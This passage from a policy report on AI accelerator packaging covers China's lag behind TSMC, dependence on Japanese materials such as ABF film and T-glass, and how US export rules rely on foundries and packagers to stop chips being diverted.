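Comparing volume gives a similar result. SJ Semiconductor's planned 16,000 wafers a month would match TSMC's volume in 2023, leaving it three years behind. Its revenue suggests 3,700 to 7,400 wafers a month, which would match TSMC's volume in 2022 or earlier.

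China is therefore about four years behind in packaging, with a plausible range of three to five, and about six years behind in logic. The packaging lag looks steady, but the logic lag is growing because SMIC's next process will be only about 20 percent denser than N+3 while TSMC moves on to new generations. These estimates reflect what China can make at all, regardless of yield. Including yields would make both lags look worse, and the yield gap is probably larger in logic.

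Whether the packaging lag stays at four years depends on how well Huawei carries out its plan to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process supplies a factor of 1.2, so the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come mostly from more silicon, which is why Epoch AI calls the plan largely a packaging roadmap. Without better circuit design, the 970 would need about 2,700 square millimetres of compute dies. With eight memory stacks, it would fill an interposer of about 4.7 reticles. SJ Semiconductor's silicon interposers reach only three reticles, so the 970 would have to use the silicon-bridge process, two years after that process's first customer trials. TSMC took about three years to get from a mechanical sample of similar size to volume production. If SJ Semiconductor takes as long, packaging could start to limit Chinese accelerators just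 as the supply of HBM improves.

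## Materials and tools that packaging plants depend on

Packaging plants in Arizona and Jiangyin serve different customers but need many of the same materials and tools. A single firm has most of the market for several of these, and many of those firms are Japanese. If packaging spreads to more countries but every new plant buys from the same suppliers, the power to withhold supply may shift from TSMC to companies such as Ajinomoto and Disco, and to the Japanese government.

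The table lists the main inputs. The shares for tools are rough industry estimates from the mid-2020s, and they vary with how analysts define each market.

| Input | Leading supplier | Share | Nearest substitute | Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up film | Ajinomoto, Japan | over 95% | Sekisui Chemical, Japan | small batches |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo, Japan | about 90% | Taiwan Glass, Taiwan | limited |
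| Large substrates | Ibiden, Japan | no majority | Unimicron, Taiwan | small batches |
| Die bonders using solder | ASMPT, Singapore | no majority | Besi, Netherlands; Hanmi, South Korea | early products |
| Hybrid bonders for single dies | Besi, Netherlands | well over half | ASMPT, Singapore | mostly whole-wafer versions |
| Grinders and dicing saws | Disco, Japan | 70–80% | Tokyo Seimitsu, Japan | simpler models |
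| Packaging lithography | Canon, Japan | uncertain | AMIES, China; ASML, Netherlands | in volume |
| Testers for processors | Advantest, Japan | more than half | Teradyne, United States | mostly for simpler chips |

### Ajinomoto's film

Substrate makers start with a core of glass cloth soaked in resin. They press a thin insulating film onto each side, drill tiny holes in it with a laser, plate copper wiring on top and repeat the process for every layer. For the insulation, nearly all of them use Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), which the Japanese food company Ajinomoto launched in 1999. The company reportedly has more than 95 percent of the world market, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026), and its electronic materials business earned an operating margin above 50 percent in the year to March 2026.

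Each new generation of accelerator needs more film because its substrate is larger and has more layers. The Chinese broker Zhongtai Securities (2026), in *AI封装升级驱动 供给刚性缺口下国产替代窗口已至*, calculates the increase from the product sizes Ibiden expects. A leading substrate measured 80 millimetres square in 2025 and had nine build-up layers on each side. By 2028 it should measure 110 millimetres square and have twelve. With 1.89 times the area and 1.33 times the layers, it would need about 2.5 times as much film. Zhongtai expects world demand for the film to rise from 14.2 million square metres in 2024 to 41.2 million in 2028.

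The film costs very little per accelerator. Ajinomoto's electronic materials business had sales of ¥100.7 billion (about $640 million), and Zhongtai's growth rate implies demand of 18.5 million square metres in 2025. That puts the price at about $35 per square metre. The 18 layers in the 2025 substrate use 0.115 square metres of film, worth about $4, or perhaps twice that with waste. DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reports an increase due in the third quarter of 2026, which would add only two or three dollars per accelerator. Buyers would pay many times the current price rather than go without, so a refusal to sell would hurt them far more than any likely price rise.

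Reports disagree on how scarce the film is. *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips* (Song, 2026) reported in August that Ajinomoto's lines were running at virtually full capacity and that the company would prioritize AI and other high-end products. Zhongtai says that delivery takes more than six months and that customers have reserved some capacity into 2027. But DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026) reports that Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, had said existing capacity would meet demand until 2030.

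Both accounts could be true, because lines that are full on one shift could produce much more once Ajinomoto has hired and trained more workers. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), a digest of the company's September briefing, notes that Ajinomoto can raise output by moving from one shift to several. Song cites the 2032 opening of Ajinomoto's third plant as a reason to expect a long shortage, but Ajinomoto is building that plant for demand after 2030. The film shortage could therefore end well before the plant opens.

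Accelerator designers also have some protection because other industries use so much film. Zhongtai estimates that AI accounted for 30 percent of demand in 2024, so AI companies could have more than tripled their supply by outbidding all other buyers. Zhongtai expects AI's share to reach 68 percent by 2028, when outbidding everyone else would increase their supply by less than 50 percent.

### A cut in supplies to China

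*Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026) reported in August that Ajinomoto had told mainland Chinese customers to expect less film. China makes under 5 percent of the film it uses. According to Zhongtai, Ajinomoto attributed the cut to an expected capacity shortage. James notes that the cut followed Beijing's restrictions on rare earth exports, so politics may have played a part. But a company that puts high-end products first would also tend to cut supply to Chinese substrate makers, because most of them make simpler products.

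A 30 percent cut in film supply would not stop Huawei. The 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would need about 170,000 square metres of film, at 0.115 square metres each, which is less than 1 percent of world demand. Even with heavy waste, Chinese substrate makers could serve Huawei first and leave other customers short. Huawei could also import finished substrates that already contain the film.

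A complete refusal that covered finished substrates would be much more serious. China could not stockpile film as it did HBM, because its uncured resin has a limited shelf life even in cold storage. There is little sign that the August cut has slowed Chinese packaging so far. SJ Semiconductor partly blamed core materials for its weak growth, but the slowdown began before the cut.

### The shortage of glass cloth

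The glass cloth in a substrate's core restrains the resin around it, which would otherwise expand much more than the silicon above when heated. For large packages, substrate makers want T-glass, which expands by only 2.8 parts per million per degree, about the same as silicon. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) puts Nittobo's share of T-glass at about 90 percent.

Fibreglass cloth was already in short supply in June 2025, when DIGITIMES reported that Nittobo had raised its prices by as much as 20 percent and that senior executives from NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft were visiting the company to secure supplies. A year later, *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) listed low-expansion cloth among the scarcest products. In August 2026 Nittobo said its planned T-glass price increases were largely complete. Its president, Hisanobu Hayashi,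 said demand was so strong that even tripling capacity "will not be enough", according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*.

In November, Nittobo added another ¥20 billion ($127 million) to its expansion plans, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026). The table lists the main projects for film, cloth and substrates.

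| Project | Planned increase | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nittobo, Fukushima | low-expansion cloth capacity up by about 200% | supply starts July 2027 |
| Nittobo, Taiwan | twice the 2025 level | by March 2028 |
| Nittobo, all T-glass | 3 times the level of the year to March 2026 | year to March 2029 |
| Nittobo, all T-glass, revised | 3.6 times the same level | fiscal 2029 |
| Taiwan Glass | high-grade lines from four to twelve | 2026 |
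| Ajinomoto, Gunma | staged expansion of a plant opened in 2025 | through 2030 |
| Ajinomoto, Gifu | not given | 2032 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Vietnam | about $1.2 billion of substrate investment | not given |

New cloth capacity takes roughly two years to build. Japan's economy ministry approved the Fukushima project in August 2025 and offered up to ¥2.4 billion towards its cost of about ¥7.2 billion, according to the ministry's summary of the plan. First supply is due 23 months after approval. Nittobo allowed 18 to 30 months for similar projects in Fukushima and Taiwan, according to a company notice from December 2019. A cloth plant therefore costs far less than TSMC's packaging plants in Chiayi but takes about as long to build, so if demand for both jumps at once, new cloth supply will arrive no sooner than new packaging capacity.

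### Whether the shortages cut accelerator output

Finished substrates also became scarce in 2026. NVIDIA, AMD and the large cloud companies reserved capacity through 2028 and pressed suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030 (Wang, 2026, *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*). Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* cites substrate price increases of 5 to 10 percent for the second half of the year and more than 30 percent on the spot market.

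Larger packages make the shortage worse. A standard manufacturing panel yields 270 substrates of 830 square millimetres but only 20 of 10,000 square millimetres, according to a calculation by the Korean broker Meritz Securities that Song cites. A substrate maker may therefore ship fewer substrates even while its sales to AI companies grow quickly.

Substrates are a possible bottleneck, but no single firm or country can deny them to others. Ibiden is an important supplier to NVIDIA, and Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus in Taiwan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea and AT&S in Austria also make advanced substrates. These companies are short of inputs. Unimicron's chairman, Sam Hsieh, described critical shortages of upstream materials in September, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (2026).

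The evidence that any of this reduced accelerator output is weak. TrendForce wrote in April that the cloth shortage was affecting lead times and costs across the AI server supply chain, but it did not estimate any loss of accelerator output. C.C. Wei named wafers and packaging capacity, not substrates, as TSMC's limits in 2026. If finished modules had been piling up for lack of substrates, TSMC would have had little reason to keep adding CoWoS lines so quickly.

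AI companies also got the scarce cloth first. TrendForce cites a circuit-board executive who told Nikkei that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026, while Apple reportedly had to send executives to Japan to negotiate for its share. The shortage probably delayed some accelerators, but it seems to have hurt makers of phones and other devices more. Smaller accelerator designers may have suffered too. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* cites an industry source who said he had never before seen NVIDIA go directly to suppliers this far upstream, and it raises the concern that rivals will have to compete for what remains.

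### Why tools give a supplier less power

A packaging plant uses up film and cloth with every batch, so it would have to stop soon after deliveries did. Tools last for years, so if Disco refused to sell grinders and saws to a plant, the plant could not expand but could keep running the machines it already had. Those machines still need new saw blades, new grinding wheels and spare parts. Disco sells many of these itself, and could do more damage by withholding blades than saws.

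Besi's lead in hybrid bonding matters less for now because several companies make the solder bonders that CoWoS uses. Plants need Besi's most accurate machines only to stack processors with hybrid bonding, or to stack HBM if memory makers adopt the method. Wider use of hybrid bonding for either purpose would make the Netherlands, where Besi is based, more important to packaging.

Advantest's advantage comes from the work required to switch testers. Chip designers write long test programs for a particular tester, and the plant buys fixtures that fit it. A designer that moved to Teradyne would have to redo much of that work, but the delay would probably be months rather than years because Teradyne already tests advanced processors.

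### What China makes and what it imports

Chinese toolmakers have done best in packaging lithography. AMIES, an offshoot of the Shanghai lithography company SMEE, delivered its 500th packaging tool in August 2025 and says it has about a third of the world market. The company itself is the main source for that figure, and its share by value is probably lower. Still, China doesn't depend on Canon for this step the way its chip fabs depend on foreign scanners.

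Several other tools in the CoWoS process resemble those in an ordinary fab, and Chinese companies have made them for years. NAURA and AMEC sell machines that etch deep holes for vias, ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary sells copper plating equipment, and Hwatsing sells polishing and wafer-thinning machines. Piotech makes hybrid bonders that join whole wafers. The Chinese company GL Tech bought ADT, an established Israeli manufacturer of dicing equipment.

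China still imports most high-end die bonders, the most precise grinders and saws, and testers for large processors. Chinese testers sell well for power and analogue chips, which need far fewer connections and much lower speeds than an accelerator. A Chinese packager could probably build a CoWoS-S line with mostly domestic equipment if it accepted lower output and yield, but it would struggle to test the largest accelerators as thoroughly as TSMC's customers do.

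Materials are the weaker point. Zhongtai reports that two Chinese films, one from Huazheng and one from a company owned by Lotus Holdings, have reached small-batch supply, while customers are still testing others. The coating machine needs a die head with surface roughness of no more than 0.1 micrometres, which Chinese equipment does not yet achieve, and a filler ratio more than 10 percent off target changes the film's electrical properties. Zhongtai writes for investors in such companies and has a reason to be optimistic, so its admission that these gaps remain is more convincing than its claim that domestic suppliers have an opportunity.

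Chinese production of large substrates is at a similar stage. 中财网's *AI算力爆发驱动ABF膜量价齐升 国产替代加速* (2026) reports that Fastprint makes advanced substrates in small batches and that Shennan Circuits is still qualifying its products. Huawei made hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips in 2025, so it must have imported many of their substrates, bought them from foreign-owned plants in China, or got more from Chinese makers than those companies disclose.

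### Whether control moves to the inputs

As packaging spreads to more companies, these suppliers become more important even if their market shares do not change. A plant in Arizona would still rely on film and cloth from Japan. A government that wants to block access to advanced packaging can now work through TSMC. Once Intel, ASE and Amkor also package accelerators in volume, it would need the cooperation of all four companies, but still of only one film maker. Intel's growth also makes substrate makers more important, because EMIB substrates are harder to make than those for CoWoS.

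Japan might hesitate to use this power because China buys Japanese materials and controls supplies that Japanese industry needs, including rare earths. In September 2026 China imposed duties of up to 99.2 percent on Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical*). The dispute suggests how Beijing could respond to a refusal, although it does not directly concern packaging.

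Sceptics reply that such inputs are small products that customers can buy elsewhere or design their own products to avoid within a few years. Glass cloth is the best test of this claim because its shortage has lasted long enough for customers and rival suppliers to react.

Rivals responded fairly quickly. CENS, a Taiwanese trade publication, reports that Taiwan Glass has certification for low-expansion cloth and is tripling its high-grade lines. Asahi Kasei of Japan announced its entry into the market in April 2026, according to DIGITIMES. Nittobo says in its annual report for the year to March 2026 that it expects companies in Japan and abroad to catch up technically. But DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求* (2026) judged in August that effective supply still came from Nittobo and a few others, because new capacity adds to that supply only after yields rise and customers approve the cloth.

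Nittobo's expansion makes it harder for rivals to gain share. If it now makes 90 of every 100 units of T-glass and triples its output to 270, its rivals would have to increase theirs from 10 units to about 116, nearly twelvefold, to reach a 30 percent share. Nittobo also appears to be holding prices down partly to protect its position. According to a Chinese report cited by TrendForce, Nittobo prefers stable prices because they support its expansion and strengthen its market position.

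Efforts to redesign substrates without T-glass have made less progress. According to TrendForce, quartz cloth expands even less than T-glass, but it costs more and its hardness interferes with drilling and lamination. Another option is to replace the cloth core with a solid sheet of glass. *JNTC-TOPPAN glass substrate push signals AI packaging supply-chain shift* (Yu, 2026) describes glass substrates as close to commercial adoption, with organic ones still widely used. Zhongtai expects manufacturers to build the layers on top of a glass core with ABF and to use more of it. Switching to glass cores would therefore reduce dependence on Nittobo's cloth but increase dependence on Ajinomoto's ABF.

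Eighteen months after the shortage became public, customers have several possible second sources of glass cloth but no substitute at scale. If Taiwan Glass and Asahi Kasei win approval and increase production on a normal schedule, a designer could probably do without Nittobo by about 2028. The sceptics' estimate of a few years therefore looks right for Nittobo's power, but it is less convincing for Japan's, since Asahi Kasei is also Japanese. In film, the only established alternative to Ajinomoto's product comes from Sekisui, another Japanese company. Zhongtai reports that TOPPAN and Nan Ya already buy Sekisui's film, and QYResearch's *ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film)* repeats Sekisui's claim that it works on existing production lines. A substrate maker can thus replace Ajinomoto more easily than it can stop relying on Japanese suppliers.

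## How export rules use packaging firms

The United States relies on packaging firms to help enforce its export controls on AI chips. Since January 2025, a foundry that makes an advanced die for a little-known designer has often needed either a licence or a statement about the finished chip from a trusted packager. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, introduced this system three months after TSMC's dies turned up in a Huawei accelerator.

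### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

American rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights opened Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a compute die from TSMC. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

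In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made on its 7-nanometre and more advanced processes. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore, to the Entity List, which names firms that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Sophgo was one of them. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since American law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. By SemiAnalysis's count, the transactions covered 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for more than 1.4 million Ascend 910Cs.

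TSMC could miss this because a foundry handles dies, not finished accelerators. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But TSMC's work ended before anyone attached memory, and a Chinese firm almost certainly did the packaging. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a customer can order dies just under the limit and hire an OSAT to combine them into a product above it. The customer's contract may forbid the foundry from studying the design files, and the files may not reveal the chip's performance anyway.

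### The presumption and three ways to overturn it

American law restricts chip exports by performance. The main measure, total processing performance, is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800 and falls into the most restricted category, 3A090.a. So does a chip that scores at least 1,600 in total and at least 5.92 per square millimetre of advanced logic.

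A foundry cannot easily check these figures, but it knows which process it used and how large the die is. The January 2025 rule therefore starts from the process. If a foundry makes a logic die on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, both the foundry and the packager must presume that the die belongs in 3A090.a. They can overturn the presumption in three ways:

1. An approved or authorized designer states that the chip's performance is below the limits. BIS began with 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, Apple and MediaTek. Authorized designers are companies based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, without a Chinese parent, whose foundry reports to BIS on them every quarter.
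2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

If none of these applies, the companies must follow the licensing rules for restricted chips. For packages without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule omits 2028, presumably by mistake, so read literally, the limit would fall back to 30 billion that year.

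The list of approved OSATs has 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, Powertech, Intel, Samsung, UMC and TSMC. Companies based in China cannot join, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information. JCET, Tongfu and SJ Semiconductor therefore cannot vouch for a chip. An approved OSAT can apparently vouch for chips it packages in China, since only the foundry's own packaging has to take place outside the country. Amkor, for example, has a plant in Shanghai.

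A packager doesn't need approval to work for an approved designer. KYEC, which tests chips for NVIDIA, is not on the list of approved packagers, but NVIDIA's own statement is enough.

### The Sophgo die under the rule

To estimate the number of transistors in a package, a foundry or OSAT can multiply each die's area by the density of its process and add up the results:

N = d₁A₁ + d₂A₂ + … + dₙAₙ

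According to BIS's February 2025 correction to the rule, this figure may be well above the true number, so a package under the limit is safe. In close cases, companies can count transistors from the design file instead. The table gives the largest total die area within the limits, based on published estimates of transistor density.

| TSMC process | Million transistors per mm² | Area at 30 billion | Area at 40 billion |
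|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre | 91 | 330 mm² | 440 mm² |
| 5-nanometre | 137 | 219 mm² | 292 mm² |
| 3-nanometre | 224 | 134 mm² | 179 mm² |

The compute die in the Ascend 910C measures about 665 square millimetres. On TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a die that size has about 60.5 billion transistors, twice the limit of 30 billion. If Sophgo had ordered this die in February 2025, TSMC would have had to presume that the die was restricted. Sophgo was not an approved designer and, as a Chinese company, could not be an authorized one. No packager could truthfully have attested that the die had fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence, and it could have worked that out by itself before packaging began.

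The packager's role matters if the buyer splits the design. Suppose a front company in Singapore orders three smaller dies, each 222 square millimetres with about 20 billion transistors. If ASE puts all three in one package, the total is again 60.5 billion and ASE cannot vouch for it. If the buyer asks TSMC to send the dies to Tongfu in China, Tongfu cannot give a valid attestation, whatever the count. TSMC must then get a licence or keep the dies. In early 2025, Chinese trade media reported that TSMC had warned Chinese designers it would hold back such shipments without proof of approved packaging.

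However, if ASE packages each die separately, it can truthfully attest that each package has 20 billion transistors, and the front company can connect the packages on a circuit board. The system would perform worse, but Huawei already builds systems from many weak chips.

A package below the limit may also be more powerful than its transistor count suggests. NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has 80 billion transistors and a total processing performance of about 15,800, or nearly 200 points per billion transistors. At that ratio, a 20-billion-transistor die would score about 4,000, or 18 points per square millimetre. The law would restrict such a chip, but its transistor count would not indicate this. BIS considers it very unlikely that a chip under the limit is an advanced AI chip. That is probably true of ordinary products, but less likely to be true of a chip designed to stay under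 the limit.

### Amendments up to December 2026

The rule was still in force in early December 2026, but BIS had made it much stricter for designers in certain countries. The first change delayed the date on which companies in Taiwan and allied countries would lose automatic authorized status. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer will have to apply for approval and will keep authorized status for only 180 days while it waits.

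BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the larger change, which took effect on 19 November. Most of the rule concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also limits whose chips a packaging firm can vouch for. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), a report in the Korean trade publication ETNews, attestations by foundries and packaging firms no longer count if the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

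| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as NVIDIA | its own statement | its own statement |
| In Taiwan or certain allied countries, not yet approved | its own statement, with reports to BIS | the same until 31 December, then only for 180 days after applying |
| In Singapore or one of the other four countries | transistor count from the foundry or an approved OSAT | approval by BIS, or a licence |
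| In China or with a Chinese parent | transistor count from the foundry or an approved OSAT | a licence |

The front company in Singapore can therefore no longer get its small dies by having ASE package them one at a time. According to ETNews, the change is meant to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces that each stay under the limit. ETNews also reports concern that Samsung's foundry and the Korean OSATs will suffer, because small designers without approval were the main users of the routes the change closed.

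In the same rule, BIS replaced a worldwide licence requirement for the most restricted chips with one covering only particular destinations, including the five added countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still adjust the details.

A packager's statement about a chip now helps mainly designers in countries that BIS considers less risky, such as a small European firm that has not sought approval. For the customers most likely to divert chips, BIS relied on packagers for less than two years before deciding to vet the designers itself. BIS has not published evidence that any approved packager lied. The change makes sense even if all of them were honest, because a packager counting honestly could not expose a design split across several packages.

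### Memory sold alone and memory in a package

Export controls on HBM also depend on packaging, because different rules apply to a memory stack before and after a plant mounts it beside a processor. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* points out that governments could not single out HBM without this separate packaging step.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* introduced a licence requirement for sending China or Macau memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. Each HBM4 stack in a Rubin GPU transfers up to 2,750 gigabytes per second. If a stack covers about 121 square millimetres, like those in Epoch AI's model, it transfers up to about 23 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, more than ten times the limit.

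The HBM control does not cover memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The performance limits for accelerators apply to that package instead. A seller cannot use this exclusion by attaching an HBM stack to a simple logic die that only controls the memory, because BIS still treats that combination as HBM.

A package with a weak but genuine processor and plenty of HBM can therefore pass both tests. In 2025 SemiAnalysis described packages with a cheap logic die and HBM attached with solder that melted at a low temperature, so that a buyer in China could remove the memory and reuse it. The packager could count every part correctly and still help to evade the controls. To catch such a scheme, it would have to ask why anyone wanted such an odd product.

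Older, slower HBM can go to China under an exception that requires it to be sent straight to the packaging site. The US government's export-filing notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* explains that this requirement is meant to prevent diversion. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the exception covers memory below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The seller must be based in the United States or certain allied countries, and the chip's designer must buy the memory directly.

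The packaging site must then send the producer a written confirmation, and the finished product must stay below the limits for accelerators. BIS also excludes distributors and any Chinese site that makes advanced chips. Exporters must report large discrepancies. These conditions let BIS compare the memory that enters a plant with the products that leave it. They could not affect the millions of stacks, worth more than $1 billion according to AI Frontiers, that Chinese companies bought before the controls began.

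BIS has also restricted China's ability to make its own HBM, partly by using a packaging feature to identify such memory. In January 2025 BIS expanded its definition of advanced memory to include dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, which stacking requires. A Chinese plant that makes such dies counts as an advanced facility even if its transistors are fairly old-fashioned, so selling it chipmaking tools generally requires a licence.

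### Packaging tools and listed firms

Controls on packaging tools are weaker than those on lithography. In December 2024 BIS restricted 24 more types of chipmaking tools, mainly to keep China from producing advanced dies and HBM. Packaging lines use some of the same tools as chip fabs, but the new controls did not mainly target the grinders, saws and solder bonders specific to packaging.

BIS also tightened controls on parts for Chinese toolmakers that month. Exporters already needed a licence to supply certain parts to Chinese companies that built front-end equipment. BIS removed the words that limited this control to the front end, because exporters had trouble telling front-end equipment from packaging equipment and a company could claim to be building packaging tools while using the parts for something else. A Chinese packager may therefore be able to import a Japanese machine more easily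 than a Chinese toolmaker can import American parts to build one.

BIS can also put individual companies on the Entity List. In December 2024 it added 140 companies in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The additions included the toolmakers Piotech and ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary, but not JCET, Tongfu or Huatian. Listing Tongfu would also hurt its American customer AMD.

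SJ Semiconductor has been on the Entity List since December 2020, when BIS added it together with SMIC, then one of its shareholders. The listing may have slowed the company down or raised its costs, but it could still buy tools in Japan and China, and it has since brought silicon interposers into large-scale production.

The rules also leave a gap for subsidiaries of listed companies. In 2025 BIS applied its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended the change within weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company can set up a packaging subsidiary that is not automatically subject to the same restrictions.

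American controls on tools work poorly if Japanese and Dutch companies can sell similar tools. Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have matched parts of the American rules, but mostly for chip fabrication.

| Government | Main controls | Effect on packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC since June 2025; protection of key technologies since December 2023 | the protected technologies include wafer-level packaging |
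| Japan | 23 types of tools since July 2023 | covers deposition, etching and lithography, but not Disco's saws and grinders |
| Netherlands | immersion lithography and some deposition tools since September 2023 | does not cover Besi's bonders |
| South Korea | mainly compliance with American rules | Samsung and SK hynix need American licences to sell HBM to China |

BIS applies its export rules to Korean memory and Taiwanese dies by claiming authority over foreign products made with American technology. The December 2024 tool controls work in a similar way but exempt Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. Washington therefore depends most on voluntary cooperation from these two countries, which make many of the best packaging tools.

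### Whether packagers make good inspectors

Packagers have an advantage as inspectors because they are the first to handle a complete accelerator. A foundry may not know how many dies will go into a package or whether HBM will sit beside them, and a customs officer sees only sealed boxes. TSMC's estimated capacity allows at most about 24 million accelerator packages a year, which is few enough to track. Each one is worth thousands of dollars or more, so serial numbers and careful records would add almost nothing to the cost.

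In the Sophgo case, an independent packager that received the dies could have noticed the HBM, the size of the order and the delivery address. It might have raised the alarm after a few thousand accelerators instead of a million. But the dies went to a packager in China, where nobody had to report anything to BIS, and the first outside check was a laboratory teardown of a finished product.

Even an approved packager can falsify its records. Suppose a plant receives parts for 10,000 accelerators and 98 percent of the packages work, but it reports a yield of 90 percent. It could then sell 800 accelerators secretly and record them as scrap. To detect this, an inspector would have to count the failed packages as well as the good ones. A packager also cannot tell where a chip goes after its first sale, so an NVIDIA accelerator can pass every check at the packaging stage and still be bought by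 a smuggler from a data centre in Malaysia.

One objection is that inspection gets weaker as packaging spreads. If each of *n* packagers has a probability *q* of accepting a false order, the chance that at least one accepts it is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* at 2 percent, the chance is about 6 percent for three packagers and 38 percent for 24. These figures overstate how easy evasion is, because a buyer cannot approach 24 companies without attracting attention, and qualifying a large package takes months. Still, more packagers mean more staff to train and more records to audit. BIS evidently saw this difficulty and required the foundries to file the regular reports on authorized designers, because so few foundries can make these chips.

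The number of approved companies matters more than the number of plants. A new ASE plant in Penang adds a site to inspect, but the same company is still responsible for its attestations. A TSMC plant in Arizona would make inspection easier, since American officials could visit it without another government's permission. Because BIS controls the list of approved companies, a Chinese packager could not vouch for a TSMC die even if it became as good at packaging as TSMC.

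The system depends on the foundry withholding dies. TSMC must refuse to ship a suspicious die without a licence, so anyone trying to evade the rules has to use a packager that BIS trusts or find dies elsewhere. In practice, SMIC has no such duty when it supplies Huawei, which can send SMIC's dies to any Chinese packager. The more of its dies Huawei gets from SMIC, the less BIS can learn or prevent through the companies on its list.

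## Packaging and chip fabrication compared

BIS relies on foundries more than on packagers partly because few companies can make an advanced die. The table compares CoWoS-class packaging with advanced fabrication and the EUV tools it requires. Advanced fabrication here means processes of roughly the 5-nanometre class or better, which excludes SMIC.

| | CoWoS-class packaging | Advanced fabrication | EUV tools |
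|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in volume production | TSMC, Intel, SJ Semiconductor, probably ASE | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | ASML |
| Largest firm's share | about 70%, or nearly all if TSMC's partners only finish its packages | 85–95% | 100% |
| Leading territory | Taiwan, with all of TSMC's CoWoS | Taiwan, with 69% of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2022 | Netherlands |
| Capital cost of a million accelerators a year | $0.5–1.8 billion | $2.5–4.2 billion | $0.2–0.4 billion, within the fab's cost |
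| Time to a working second source | 2–3 years | about 5 years | more than 10 years |

Packaging is less concentrated by firm than leading-edge chip fabrication or EUV lithography. Epoch AI uses a range of 85 to 95 percent for TSMC's share of wafer capacity at 5 nanometres and below, which leaves 5 to 15 percent for all other firms, including Samsung and Intel. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, reported in its summary of ASML's July results that Intel's 18A process had entered high-volume production. SiliconANGLE's *Chip gear provider ASML shares drop 11% on cautious 2026 growth outlook* (2025) calls ASML the only supplier of EUV systems in the world.

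Packaging is, however, more geographically concentrated than fabrication. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) puts 69 percent of the world's 2022 capacity for logic below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the other 31 percent in South Korea. The Korean share includes older Samsung lines, so it overstates South Korea's capacity to make accelerators. Since 2022, Intel has started EUV production in Ireland and Arizona, and TSMC has started it in Phoenix, while CoWoS packaging has stayed in Taiwan.

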